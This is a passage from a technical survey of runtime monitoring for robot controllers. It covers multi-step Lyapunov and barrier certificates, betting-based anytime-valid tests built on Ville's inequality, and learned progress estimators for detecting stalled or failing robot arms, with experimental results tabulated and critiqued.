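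In the example, any τ between 1.25 and 2 works. Ahmadi and Parrilo also show how to convert V into a function that falls at every step:

W = (1 + τ) × V(now) + τ × V(next).

The table uses τ = 1.5.

| x | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 65.10 |
| 8.4 | 8.4 | 30.45 |
| 6.3 | 6.3 | 29.93 |
| 9.45 | 9.45 | 29.30 |
| 3.78 | 3.78 | 12.29 |

W falls throughout, even where V rises, so an engineer can apply the ordinary step check to W. The only drawback is a delay of one reading, since W depends on the next value of V.

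Long and colleagues apply a broader version to policies trained by reinforcement learning. They require a weighted average of V over the next M steps to be lower than the current V. The weights can vary by state but must average at least 1. V is the policy's value function plus a correction from a neural network, and a second network outputs the weights.

One of the tasks is to swing a pendulum upright with a motor that is too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to gain momentum, so V rises and falls on the way up. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 random test states for each of three policies. In a similar task with a pole on a moving cart and M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 test states for each of two policies. These results come from sampling, so the limits described above apply.

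They also formally proved stability for smaller controllers that they trained together with the certificates. On a different pendulum, looking three steps ahead instead of one increased the area of the region with proven stability from 42.87 to 89.59. The gains were much smaller for a vehicle following a path (21.81 to 23.93) and a simplified quadrotor (103.26 to 113.53). Verification took longer with more steps.

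If the weights can be chosen freely for each state, the condition reduces to requiring that V drop below its present value at least once in the next M steps, which is easy to monitor. The docking robot's trace passes this check with M = 2 because each of its three rises is followed immediately by a reading lower than the one before the rise. A robot that drifted from 4 to 4.2 and then 4.4 would fail.

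The relaxed check is slower, because a monitor with M = 15 may have to wait for 15 more readings before it can report a violation. It also gives weaker protection than an ordinary Lyapunov function. A run that starts where V is at most 2 never leaves that region under the one-step condition, but Long and colleagues point out that it can leave for a while under the multi-step condition. That could be dangerous if there is a wall just outside the region.

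A safety function therefore needs an explicit limit on the temporary rise. Wooding and colleagues include one in their certificates, where high values are dangerous. The function B must start at or below zero, may rise by at most ε in any step, and must be no higher after any k steps than before them. Unsafe states must all have values above (k − 1) × ε. With k = 3 and ε = 0.5, for example, B could go from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, but it would have to be back at 0 or below at the third step. Every unsafe state has a value above 1, so the run would stay safe.

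## Checking a decrease that holds only on average

In a random system, where wheels can slip or gusts can push a drone around, even a correct certificate moves the wrong way at some steps. Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step either takes the robot 0.01 closer or makes it slip back by 0.01, and it normally slips with probability 1/4. The average change in distance per step is

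3/4 × (−0.01) + 1/4 × 0.01 = −0.005.

The robot stops once it is within 1 unit of the target. This takes about 1,800 steps, of which about 450 are slips. A step check without a tolerance would raise about 450 alarms on a robot that is working as intended. A tolerance of 0.01 would remove them all, but then the check would raise no alarm even if the robot slipped at every step.

A faulty robot differs from a healthy one only in how often it slips, and one slip is weak evidence of a fault. If a faulty robot slips half the time and a healthy one slips a quarter of the time, a single slip only doubles the odds that the robot is faulty. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many steps.

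### Supermartingale certificates

For a random system, the requirement applies to the average next value. Let f be the certificate, and let l be the allowed drift, the largest average change that the certificate permits from a given state. The expected-decrease condition is

average of f(next), given the present state ≤ f(now) + l(now).

For the robot on the hill, f is the distance and l is −0.005. If l is zero, f only has to avoid rising on average. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is no higher than its present value. A function that meets conditions of this kind is called a supermartingale certificate. It may also have to stay within fixed bounds, such as f ≥ 0, which a monitor can check at each reading without statistics.

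A *ranking supermartingale* is a function f that is never negative and falls on average by at least a fixed amount c at every step until the system reaches its target. It proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1, in at most f(start)/c steps on average. For the robot, that limit is 10/0.005, or 2,000 steps. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks as ranking supermartingales to prove that learned policies stabilise random systems. Their method also bounds how long a system takes to stabilise, which a stochastic Lyapunov function does not.

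A *stochastic barrier function* B bounds the chance that a run ever reaches an unsafe state. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average. The chance is then at most B(start), so a run that starts where B is 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of becoming unsafe.

Both proofs hold only for the model they assume, but a monitor can test the condition on the real system using the states that a single run visits.

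### Ville's inequality

The 2% limit is an example of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

Suppose the process stops the first time it reaches 20. A supermartingale cannot rise on average, so its average value when it stops is at most its starting value of 1. If it reaches 20 with probability p, those runs contribute at least 20p to that average, so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 5%. In the barrier example, an unsafe state has a value of at least 1, which is 50 times the starting value of 0.02, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/50.

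The word "ever" makes the inequality useful for live monitoring. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if someone decides in advance when to run it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) discusses the problem with collecting data until a result is significant, which it eventually will be. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. A monitor that ran an ordinary test after every reading would repeat this mistake thousands of times per run. With Ville's inequality, the 5% limit applies to the whole run, however long it lasts.

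### Betting against the certificate

To use the inequality, the monitor needs a quantity that cannot rise on average while the certificate's condition holds but tends to grow when the condition fails. Giacobbe and colleagues get one from an imaginary betting game, following the approach that Ramdas and colleagues describe. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at every step that f will change by more than the allowed drift:

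```
wealth = 1
at each step:
    choose a stake from 0 to 1
    read the next state
    score = (change in f - allowed drift) / loss bound
    wealth = wealth * (1 + stake * score)
    if wealth >= 1/δ: raise an alarm
```

The loss bound is a positive number, set before the next reading, that is large enough to keep the score from falling below −1.

For the robot on the hill, Giacobbe and colleagues use a loss bound of 0.02. A step forward gives a score of (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −1/4, and a slip gives (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = 3/4. With a stake of 0.5, a step forward multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and a slip multiplies it by 1.375. If slips have their normal probability of 1/4, the average multiplier is

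3/4 × 0.875 + 1/4 × 1.375 = 1.

The wealth therefore stays constant on average. With δ = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20, and a healthy robot has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm.

In a typical run, the wealth shrinks by about 2% per step, but the average across runs stays at 1 because a few runs have many slips and gain a lot of wealth. Ten slips in a row would multiply the wealth by 24 and raise an alarm, whereas nine would multiply it by only 17.6. If the slip probability rises to 1/2, the wealth typically grows by about 9.7% per step and passes the alarm threshold of 20 after about 32 steps.

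The false-alarm guarantee holds for any method of choosing the stakes. When the condition holds, the expected score is at most zero, so no stake can make the wealth rise on average. A bad method only makes detection slower. If the condition holds at first and fails later, the chance of an alarm before the first violation is still at most δ.

### Why the stake comes first and losses need a limit

The guarantee would fail if the monitor could choose its stake after seeing the score. It could stake 0.5 on every slip and nothing on every step forward, so its wealth would never fall. The tenth slip would then raise an alarm even for a healthy robot, which slips ten times in about 40 steps. An engineer could make this mistake, for example, by computing the stake from an average that already includes the latest reading.

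The limit on losses keeps the wealth from becoming negative. If the robot could leap forward by 0.05, the score would be −2.25, and a stake of 0.5 would multiply the wealth by −0.125. Ville's inequality does not cover a gambler who can go into debt. With unlimited credit, a gambler in a fair game can double the bet after every loss and is certain to come out ahead eventually.

Losing everything is also a problem, because a wealth of zero can never grow again, however strong the later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it. Wealth can fall to zero when the stake is 1 and the score is −1, so Giacobbe and colleagues cap the stake at 0.99 for one of their two betting methods and at 0.5 for the other.

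A loss bound has to hold on the real system, including after a fault. If f is never negative, it can't fall by more than its present value, so a cautious engineer could use that value as the loss bound. The engineer could also set the allowed drift to zero, because the true allowed drift is never higher. But on the hill, these choices would make the monitor nearly useless. At a distance of 10, a slip would score only 0.001 and a step forward −0.001. A robot that slipped half the time would make no progress, yet its average score would be zero, so the monitor would have no basis for an alarm. The better bounds depend on knowing how far the robot can move in one step.

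### How long detection takes

The best stake depends on how badly the condition fails. The next table gives the approximate number of steps until the wealth passes 20, calculated from its typical growth per step.

| Slip probability | Stake 0.25 | Stake 0.5 | Stake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (healthy) | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |
| 0.3 | 470 | 1,450 | wealth shrinks |
| 0.4 | 100 | 63 | 58 |
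| 0.5 | 56 | 32 | 22 |

A stake of 1 is best against a severe fault, but it shrinks the wealth when the slip probability is only 0.3, because the losses from steps forward outweigh the gains from slips. This happens even though the condition also fails at 0.3. Ramdas and colleagues recommend choosing bets that maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth, because successive bets multiply and their logarithms add. For independent, identically distributed readings and high thresholds, this choice also minimises the expected time to reach the threshold.

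Giacobbe and colleagues prove a limit on the delay. Suppose the expected score is at least ε at every step of a long stretch and no score exceeds 1. A monitor that starts the stretch with a wealth of 1 and uses a constant stake of ε/2 raises an alarm within N steps, with probability at least 1 − γ, if

N ≥ (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δγ)).

When the robot slips half the time, ε is 1/4. For a 95% chance of detection with δ = 0.05, the formula gives 767 steps. This is far above the typical 32 because the formula assumes a smaller stake and covers every pattern of scores with that average. Halving the size of the violation quadruples the number of steps needed for the same chance of detection. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives almost 480,000 steps, so a run can easily end before a small violation triggers an alarm.

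### Violations that begin late or occur in one place

A monitor that bets at every step is slow to detect a fault that begins late. If it stakes 0.5 each time and the robot is healthy for the first 200 steps, the monitor's wealth typically falls to about 0.016. If the slip probability then rises to 1/2, the monitor needs about 77 more steps to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 32 for a monitor started at that point.

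Giacobbe and colleagues reduce these losses by setting each stake from past scores. In the simpler of their two methods, the stake is

(sum of past scores) / (2 × sum of their squares),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. If 5 of the last 10 steps were slips, the scores add up to 2.5 and their squares to 3.125, so the stake is 0.4. If exactly a quarter of the steps were slips, the scores add up to zero and the monitor does not bet. The other method, which they call log-return, picks the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest on the past scores.

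Not all past scores are equally relevant. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting them:

- *Uniform* weighting counts every stored score equally.
- *Temporal* weighting favours recent scores, which suits a fault that has just begun.
- *Spatial* weighting favours scores from nearby states, which suits a fault that appears only in one place, such as a slippery patch that the robot crosses repeatedly.

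The engineer rarely knows in advance which weighting or neighbourhood width is best, so the monitor can divide its wealth among several accounts that bet differently and raise an alarm when their total reaches 1/δ. With five equal accounts and δ = 0.05, an account that grows alone has to multiply its share by about 100 instead of 20. Because growth is exponential, detection then takes about 54% longer, which is often a small drawback compared with relying on the wrong method.

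The monitor also keeps some wealth in reserve and uses it to open new accounts during the run. An account opened late has lost nothing, but it starts with little wealth. In some of the experiments, the monitor opens accounts every 256 observations, and the hundredth receives about 1/10,000 of the original wealth. On its own, that account takes about four times as long to raise an alarm as one that started with all the original wealth.

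For systems that run indefinitely, the change-detection method in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs. In the simplest version, the monitor starts a new bet with one unit of wealth at every step and adds up the results. With an alarm threshold of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A steps. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also shows that the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A, so a threshold of 20,000 keeps it at or below 5% for the first 1,000 steps.

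In their example with independent readings, the stricter of the two guarantees, which limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, adds a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. That delay is acceptable for a docking run with a definite end. For a controller that runs for years, faster detection might be worth an occasional false alarm.

### Experiments with known and unknown violations

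Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on three suites of simulated benchmarks, with 50 runs per setting and an alarm threshold of 20. The synthetic suite isolates different patterns of violation. The table gives the median number of observations between the start of a violation and the alarm. Both mixtures divide their wealth equally among five scales, from short to long.

| Violation | Uniform | Temporal mixture | Spatial mixture |
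|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the run | 2,126 | 2,183 | 3,351 |
| Begins late, then persists | 3,204 | 668 | 2,141 |
| Temporary | under half detected | 914 | under half detected |
| Recurs in one place | under half detected | 1,102 | 571 |

Uniform weighting is fastest only when the violation lasts throughout the run, and even then the temporal mixture is almost as fast. Of the three, only the temporal mixture detects each pattern in at least half the runs, so it is a sensible default when there is no evidence of where or when a fault will occur.

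The control suite contains a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a simple moving mass with a feedback controller, called LQR after the standard method for designing such controllers. Giacobbe and colleagues could calculate the expected change in each certificate exactly, so they knew which steps violated the condition. All three monitors here use the log-return method.

| Setting | Steps in violation | Uniform: runs detected | Temporal: runs detected | Spatial: runs detected |
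|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 24.9% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Building, 12% less heating | 37.6% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Tanks, water bursts in 45% of steps | 11.0% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| LQR, 5% weaker feedback | 100% | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| LQR, 20% weaker feedback | 100% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the building with 12% less heating, the expected score was about +0.03 at the steps that violated the condition, but about −0.01 on average over the whole run. The certificate therefore met its condition on average, so a monitor that pools all the scores has little basis for betting. Spatial weighting lets the monitor bet only in regions where the certificate has tended to rise by more than the allowed drift. With spatial weighting, the median delay was 732 observations at a 12% heating loss and 3,043 at 8%.

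In the LQR system, by contrast, the condition failed at every step, so information about location did not help. With 5% weaker feedback, each monitor missed the violation in more than half the runs. With 20% weaker feedback, the violation was four times as large as at 5%, and the uniform monitor's median delay was 2,241 observations. If the delay grows with the inverse square of the violation, detecting a 5% loss would take about 36,000 observations, more than the 32,768 in each run.

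Spatial weighting detected 83.8% of runs on average across the suite's 18 disturbed settings, compared with 29.7% for uniform weighting and 28.2% for temporal weighting. The gap is large partly because the benchmarks chosen include the building and the tanks, where violations are local. The advantage could be much smaller on a system that seldom returns to the same states.

The neural suite is closest to the problem of monitoring a learned controller, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Giacobbe and colleagues ran 16 pairs of learned controllers and learned certificates with disturbances such as slippery terrain, sensor errors and gusts. The spatial monitor raised an alarm in 43.1% of the runs, compared with about 11% for each of the other monitors. However, they had also changed the systems' dynamics to get longer runs, and nobody has verified that the certificates are valid for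 the changed systems, even without a disturbance. The alarm rates therefore can't be read as detection rates, and alarms in the undisturbed runs can't be counted as false. When the monitors checked for a small decrease instead of just no increase, they raised alarms in 72% to 81% of the same runs, but this was because the requirement was stricter, not because the monitors were better.

### An adaptive stake for barrier functions

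*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* applies the same kind of betting to a stochastic barrier function B, for which high values are dangerous. The monitor bets on the change in B without dividing it by a loss bound, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × (change in B). Since B can't fall below zero, a stake of at most 1/B(now) keeps the wealth from going negative.

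Within that limit, the stake is the sum of past changes divided by the sum of their squares. It is zero if the sum of changes is negative, and it never exceeds 100. Both sums discount old changes by a factor of 0.92 per step, so a change from eight steps ago counts about half as much as the latest one.

Without discounting, an old decrease can mask a new rise, because the monitor's sum of the changes in B is just B(now) − B(start). Suppose B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in steps of 0.02, then rises by 0.02 per step. The undiscounted sum stays negative until B is back at 0.5, so the monitor doesn't start betting until B has risen 21 times. With the discount, the sum becomes positive after eight rises, when B is only 0.26. In the paper's experiments with invalid certificates, removing the discount greatly reduced the number of alarms.

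A simpler monitor raises an alarm when B(now)/B(start) reaches 20. While the certificate is valid, B is a non-negative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality gives the same 5% bound on the probability of a false alarm. This method is equivalent to always staking the maximum, 1/B(now).

The direct method's weakness is that its alarm level depends on B's starting value. If B starts at 0.001, the alarm comes when B reaches 0.02. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when B reaches 2, although values from 1 upward may already be unsafe. The direct method also loses wealth whenever B falls, while the adaptive method can stop betting during a long decrease and keep its wealth for a later rise.

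### Patient and impatient thresholds

If a run has a known maximum length of K steps, the engineer can vary the alarm threshold over time. The paper replaces the constant 1/δ with

a^(K − t) / δ

at step t, where a is a positive number that sets the monitor's patience. The threshold always ends at 1/δ. The paper's main experiments use 400 steps and δ = 0.05.

When *a* is slightly above 1, as in the paper's default setting, the threshold starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20, so a brief disturbance early in the run is unlikely to trigger an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is still at most 5% over the whole run and at most 0.7% by the halfway point.

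With a slightly below 1, the threshold starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20 in the setting that the paper tests. This makes early detection easier but raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%. The paper proves that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. If a threshold set in advance is below 1/δ at any step, some valid betting process will break the original guarantee.

### Results on three systems

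The paper tests the adaptive and direct methods on three small simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. The barrier functions for System 1 and the original System 2 are valid, but System 2's becomes invalid when a random push begins at step 100. System 3 has a neural policy and a neural barrier function. This barrier function is invalid from the start, as the paper proves by finding a state from which B rises on average.

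The table uses a constant threshold of 20. A valid certificate should produce alarms in at most 5% of runs from any starting state. The last two columns give the share of starting states for which the observed alarm rate was above 5%.

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate, direct | Highest alarm rate, adaptive | Starts above 5%, direct | Starts above 5%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
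| 1 | valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 with push | invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| 3 | invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

The direct method detects the push in every run from some starting states, where B is very low, but it is much less sensitive elsewhere. The adaptive method works from most starting states. With the patient threshold, its share of starts above the limit falls only slightly, to 79.9% for System 2 with the push and 78.4% for System 3. Several mixtures of fixed stakes reached at most 22.4% on either system.

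In System 2 with the push, about 47% of all runs raised an alarm at the patient threshold, yet none of them left the safe set. The alarms were still correct in the statistical sense, because the certificate had become invalid. They showed that its safety guarantee no longer applied, which does not imply that the system was about to become unsafe.

In System 3, 42.9% of runs left the safe set without intervention. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than half of the exits still happened. The evidence typically took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and in a test with 100-step runs the monitor raised no alarms. The absence of an alarm in a short run is therefore only weak evidence that the certificate is valid.

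### A test on a robot arm

The paper's largest test uses π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the policy controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as unsafe. For each task, the researchers trained a barrier function on the positions and velocities of the arm and the objects from 20 fault-free runs.

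They then introduced six faults. Four rotated the policy's movement commands by 90° or more, and one of these also suppressed small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. They tested each fault on three tasks from ten starting positions, for 180 runs in total. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The table compares three thresholds, all with δ = 0.1 and a maximum of 300 steps. Without the stop, 46.1% of the runs left the workspace.

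| Threshold | Limit on false alarms, if the certificate is valid | Runs with an alarm | Runs leaving the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 72.8% | 22.2% |
| Patient | 10% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

The impatient threshold was clearly the best at preventing exits, and it raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault. But 30 runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and nobody has proved that these barrier functions are valid even without a fault. The computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands to the arm.

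With the impatient threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, although only 83 would have left the workspace. At least 54 of the stopped runs would have stayed inside. With the weaker of the two pushes, no run would have left the workspace, but the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 30, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Stopping the arm also doesn't correct the fault. When the researchers used separate recorded runs to estimate how each fault changed the arm's movements and corrected the commands to compensate, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks, up from 12, and left the workspace only once.

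When an alarm came before an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. In several runs of the bowl and drawer tasks, the fault moved the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the wealth could reach the threshold. A direct check on the arm's distance from the edge of the workspace would be a useful addition for such faults, because it needs no accumulated evidence.

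## Using learned progress estimates to catch stalled or failing robots

The docking robot's progress is easy to compute because it depends only on the positions of the robot and the dock. Many jobs for robot arms have no simple formula for progress. When a robot folds a towel, the distance from its gripper to the towel is a poor measure of progress because the arm has to move away and come back several times. A formula based on the towel's shape would require locating every fold and wrinkle, and it wouldn't work for a different job, such as pouring pebbles into a bowl. But a person watching a video of either job can tell roughly how far the robot has got.

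Engineers can train a model to make the same judgement. It takes in camera images, usually with a written instruction, and outputs a progress estimate, a number for how much of the task is done or remains. Nobody has to label the training images by hand. In a recording of a successful run that lasts T steps, the frame at step t gets the label t/T. The frame at step 50 of a 200-step recording is labelled 0.25, whatever the robot is doing at that moment. These labels are accurate only if the robot advances at a steady rate and never undoes its progress.

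### Value-order correlation

The usual test of a progress model is value-order correlation (VOC), from *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma et al., ICLR 2025). VOC is the correlation between the model's estimates and the order of the frames in time. Each frame of a successful demonstration should be nearer to completion than the one before, so the estimates should rise throughout and give a VOC near 1. Random estimates give a VOC near 0. If the model estimates the work remaining, the sign is reversed. Read this way, the docking trace would score 0.96.

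Published VOC figures are not always comparable, because some researchers use Spearman's rank correlation and others use Pearson's, which reaches 1 only if the estimates rise in a straight line. The estimates 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have a Spearman correlation of 1 with time but a Pearson correlation of about 0.90.

### Robometer and the short window

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model, Robometer, takes eight frames from the run so far and outputs a progress estimate between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete.

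The model learns from more than time labels. Some videos have a section played backwards, with labels that fall during that section. Others are paired with the wrong instruction and labelled 0 throughout. Failed runs have no obvious progress labels, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two videos shows the better attempt.

To detect failures, the monitor computes the Pearson correlation between progress and time over a sliding window and raises an alarm the first time it falls below a threshold. In the paper's illustrated examples, the window is five readings long (nine in one case) and the threshold is −0.5. Suppose the estimates are

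0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.30, 0.25

because the robot drops an object after the fourth reading. The first five readings have a correlation of −0.27, which is not low enough. The last five have a correlation of −0.76, so the alarm comes at the second reading after the drop.

The rule is less suited to detecting a plateau. If all five readings are identical, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. If they vary independently around a constant level, the correlation in a window falls below −0.5 about one time in five. The monitor therefore catches a stalled robot through noise in the estimates, usually soon but at an unpredictable time. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a movement. A slide from 0.500 to 0.496 in equal steps gives −1, as does one from 0.9 to 0.1. Requiring a minimum fall as well would prevent alarms over trivial slides but make stalls harder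 to catch, so stalls would need a separate check.

The test used 100 runs of a robot arm on seven tasks, in scenes that were not in the training data. Thirty runs succeeded and 70 failed. About half the failures were irreversible, such as spills, and in the rest the robot stalled or stopped early. The table compares Robometer with four alternatives: RoboReward, which grades progress from 1 to 5; VLAC, which estimates the change in progress between two images; the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini; and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its output. The rates are averages over the seven tasks.

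| Monitor | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 73.5% |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| VLAC | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Policy uncertainty | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Robometer had the best balance, but it raised alarms on 30% of the successful runs, including about half of those in the towel-folding and tissue-pulling tasks.

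The paper reports a headline F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of failures flagged with the share of alarms that are correct. It is misleading here because most of the runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score 0.82. The same monitor would get only 50% in the last column of the table. The paper also gives VLAC an F1 of 0.16, which is inconsistent with VLAC's rates. Those rates imply an F1 of about 0.8 if failure is the event to be detected.

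### Progress Probes and the average schedule

Robometer is slow, taking about 550 milliseconds per check on the graphics card that Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used for speed tests in *Progress Probes P²*. They instead estimate progress from numbers the robot's policy has already computed. Their policy is π0.5, the vision-language-action policy that also controlled the arm in the barrier-function test. Its network turns each image into thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an action. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Bhardwaj and colleagues fit the weights so that the sum predicts the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, in successful demonstrations.

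The monitor then compares the probe's reading with the average schedule:

lag = reading − (1 − t / mean length of successful runs).

If successful runs last 200 steps on average, the schedule at step 120 is 1 − 120/200 = 0.40. If the probe reads 0.70 at that step, the robot has more work left than scheduled, and the lag is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag exceeds a threshold set from held-out successful demonstrations.

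This is a test of lateness, not of strict monotonicity. Suppose the threshold is 0.20.

- A robot that works steadily at half speed never goes backwards, but its lag passes 0.20 after step 80.
- A fast robot might reach 0.40 by step 60 and then slip back to 0.60 by step 70. The schedule at step 70 is 0.65, so the robot is still ahead and there is no alarm.
- A robot that is on schedule at step 60 and then stalls reaches a lag of 0.20 at step 100. If it had been 0.20 ahead when it stalled, the same lag would take 80 steps to build up instead of 40.

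The robot moving at half speed and the robot that was on schedule until it stalled both have a progress estimate of 0.70 at step 120, so lag alone cannot distinguish them. The recent slope of the estimates would, because only the slow robot's estimate is still rising.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful recordings from six tasks and tested it on 600 runs, half of them failures. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A whole run's score is its highest lag. For the AUROC on single moments, people marked when each failure began, and every later moment counts as a failure.

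The baselines include two versions of SAFE, a classifier that learns from the policy's activations and, unlike the probe, needs recordings of failures. FAIL-Detect and one version of FIPER flag images or activations unlike those in successful runs. STAC and the other version of FIPER use the policy's predicted actions. "Unseen" means the monitor was trained on three tasks and tested on the other three.

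| Monitor | Whole runs | Single moments | Whole runs, unseen | Single moments, unseen | Time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.12 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.18 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 | 0.17 |
| FAIL-Detect, images | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 7.3 |
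| FIPER, images | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, actions | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 1.1 |
| STAC | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.40 |
| Robometer | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | – | 550 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | – | 550 |

The probe is by far the fastest monitor and has the best score for whole runs on unseen tasks. It is much weaker at locating the failure within a run, where seven of the nine alternatives beat it. With thresholds set so that 5% of successful runs raise an alarm, the probe flagged 19% of failures by the halfway point of the run and 64% by the end. SAFE-LSTM flagged 37% and 72%, and the fine-tuned Robometer 34% and 72%.

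Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on a real arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks. Its AUROC for single moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. An AUROC of 0.26 means that failed moments usually get a lower lag than sound ones. They suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations much. Lag is also a poor signal for this task because a robot can spill beans without falling behind schedule.

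The paper reports that the probe averages 0.78 over the six tasks, ahead of every baseline, but the six scores listed average 0.72. The scores listed for FAIL-Detect on activations average 0.76, not the 0.69 printed. When the researchers left tasks out of the training data, the probe's score on coffee beans rose to 0.84. It is hard to see why less relevant training would help so much. With only 20 runs per task, these figures are too uncertain to rank the monitors.

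### A model that follows the clock

The main objection to all of these models is that their labels track elapsed time, which increases even when the robot makes no progress. If the robot in a 200-step demonstration drops a spoon at step 100 and spends ten steps picking it up, the labels still rise from 0.50 to 0.55. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *UR-VC* that the label rises by the same 0.05 over any ten steps of that recording, whether the robot is doing the job or undoing it.

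A model can therefore fit its training data well by estimating how much time has passed. Its VOC would be perfect even on a recording of a stalled robot. It would be useless as a monitor, because Robometer's window correlation would stay at 1 during the stall, and the lag in Progress Probes would stay at zero as the model's progress estimate kept rising on schedule.

How easily a model can base its progress estimate on elapsed time depends on its input. Progress Probes uses only the activations for the current observation. If the robot freezes and the image stays the same, the reading must also stay roughly constant, and the lag grows. A model that sees the history of the run can infer elapsed time more easily. Robometer's training makes this harder by cutting every video to eight frames between random start and end points.

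But elapsed time also affects the lag in Progress Probes, because the schedule keeps falling after the average run would have ended. At step 240 the schedule is −0.20, so even a reading of 0 gives a lag of 0.20. A broken probe that always read 0.5 would still give longer runs a higher maximum lag. If failed runs continue to the time limit while successful ones stop early, as is common, part of the AUROC of 0.909 could come from run length. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* found this problem on another set of robot tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues include no baseline that uses only the step number in their comparison, and adding one would show how much the activations contribute.

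*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks that tests directly for clock-following. In its Cycle-VOC test, a model watches a successful run forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. Its progress estimates should rise in the first half and fall in the second. If the model follows the clock, its estimates rise in both halves, so it scores 1 for the first and −1 for the second, an average of 0. Another test, Memory-VOC, uses successful runs in which the scene looks much the same at several points, though the robot is further through the task each time. The table gives scores out of 100.

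| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| Robometer | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 |

TOPReward estimates progress from the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the statement that the task is complete. It scores higher than Robometer on VOC, but its Cycle-VOC of 25.3 implies that its estimates mostly kept rising while the video ran backwards. Its high Memory-VOC is weak evidence of memory, since an estimate that tracked only elapsed time would score 100.

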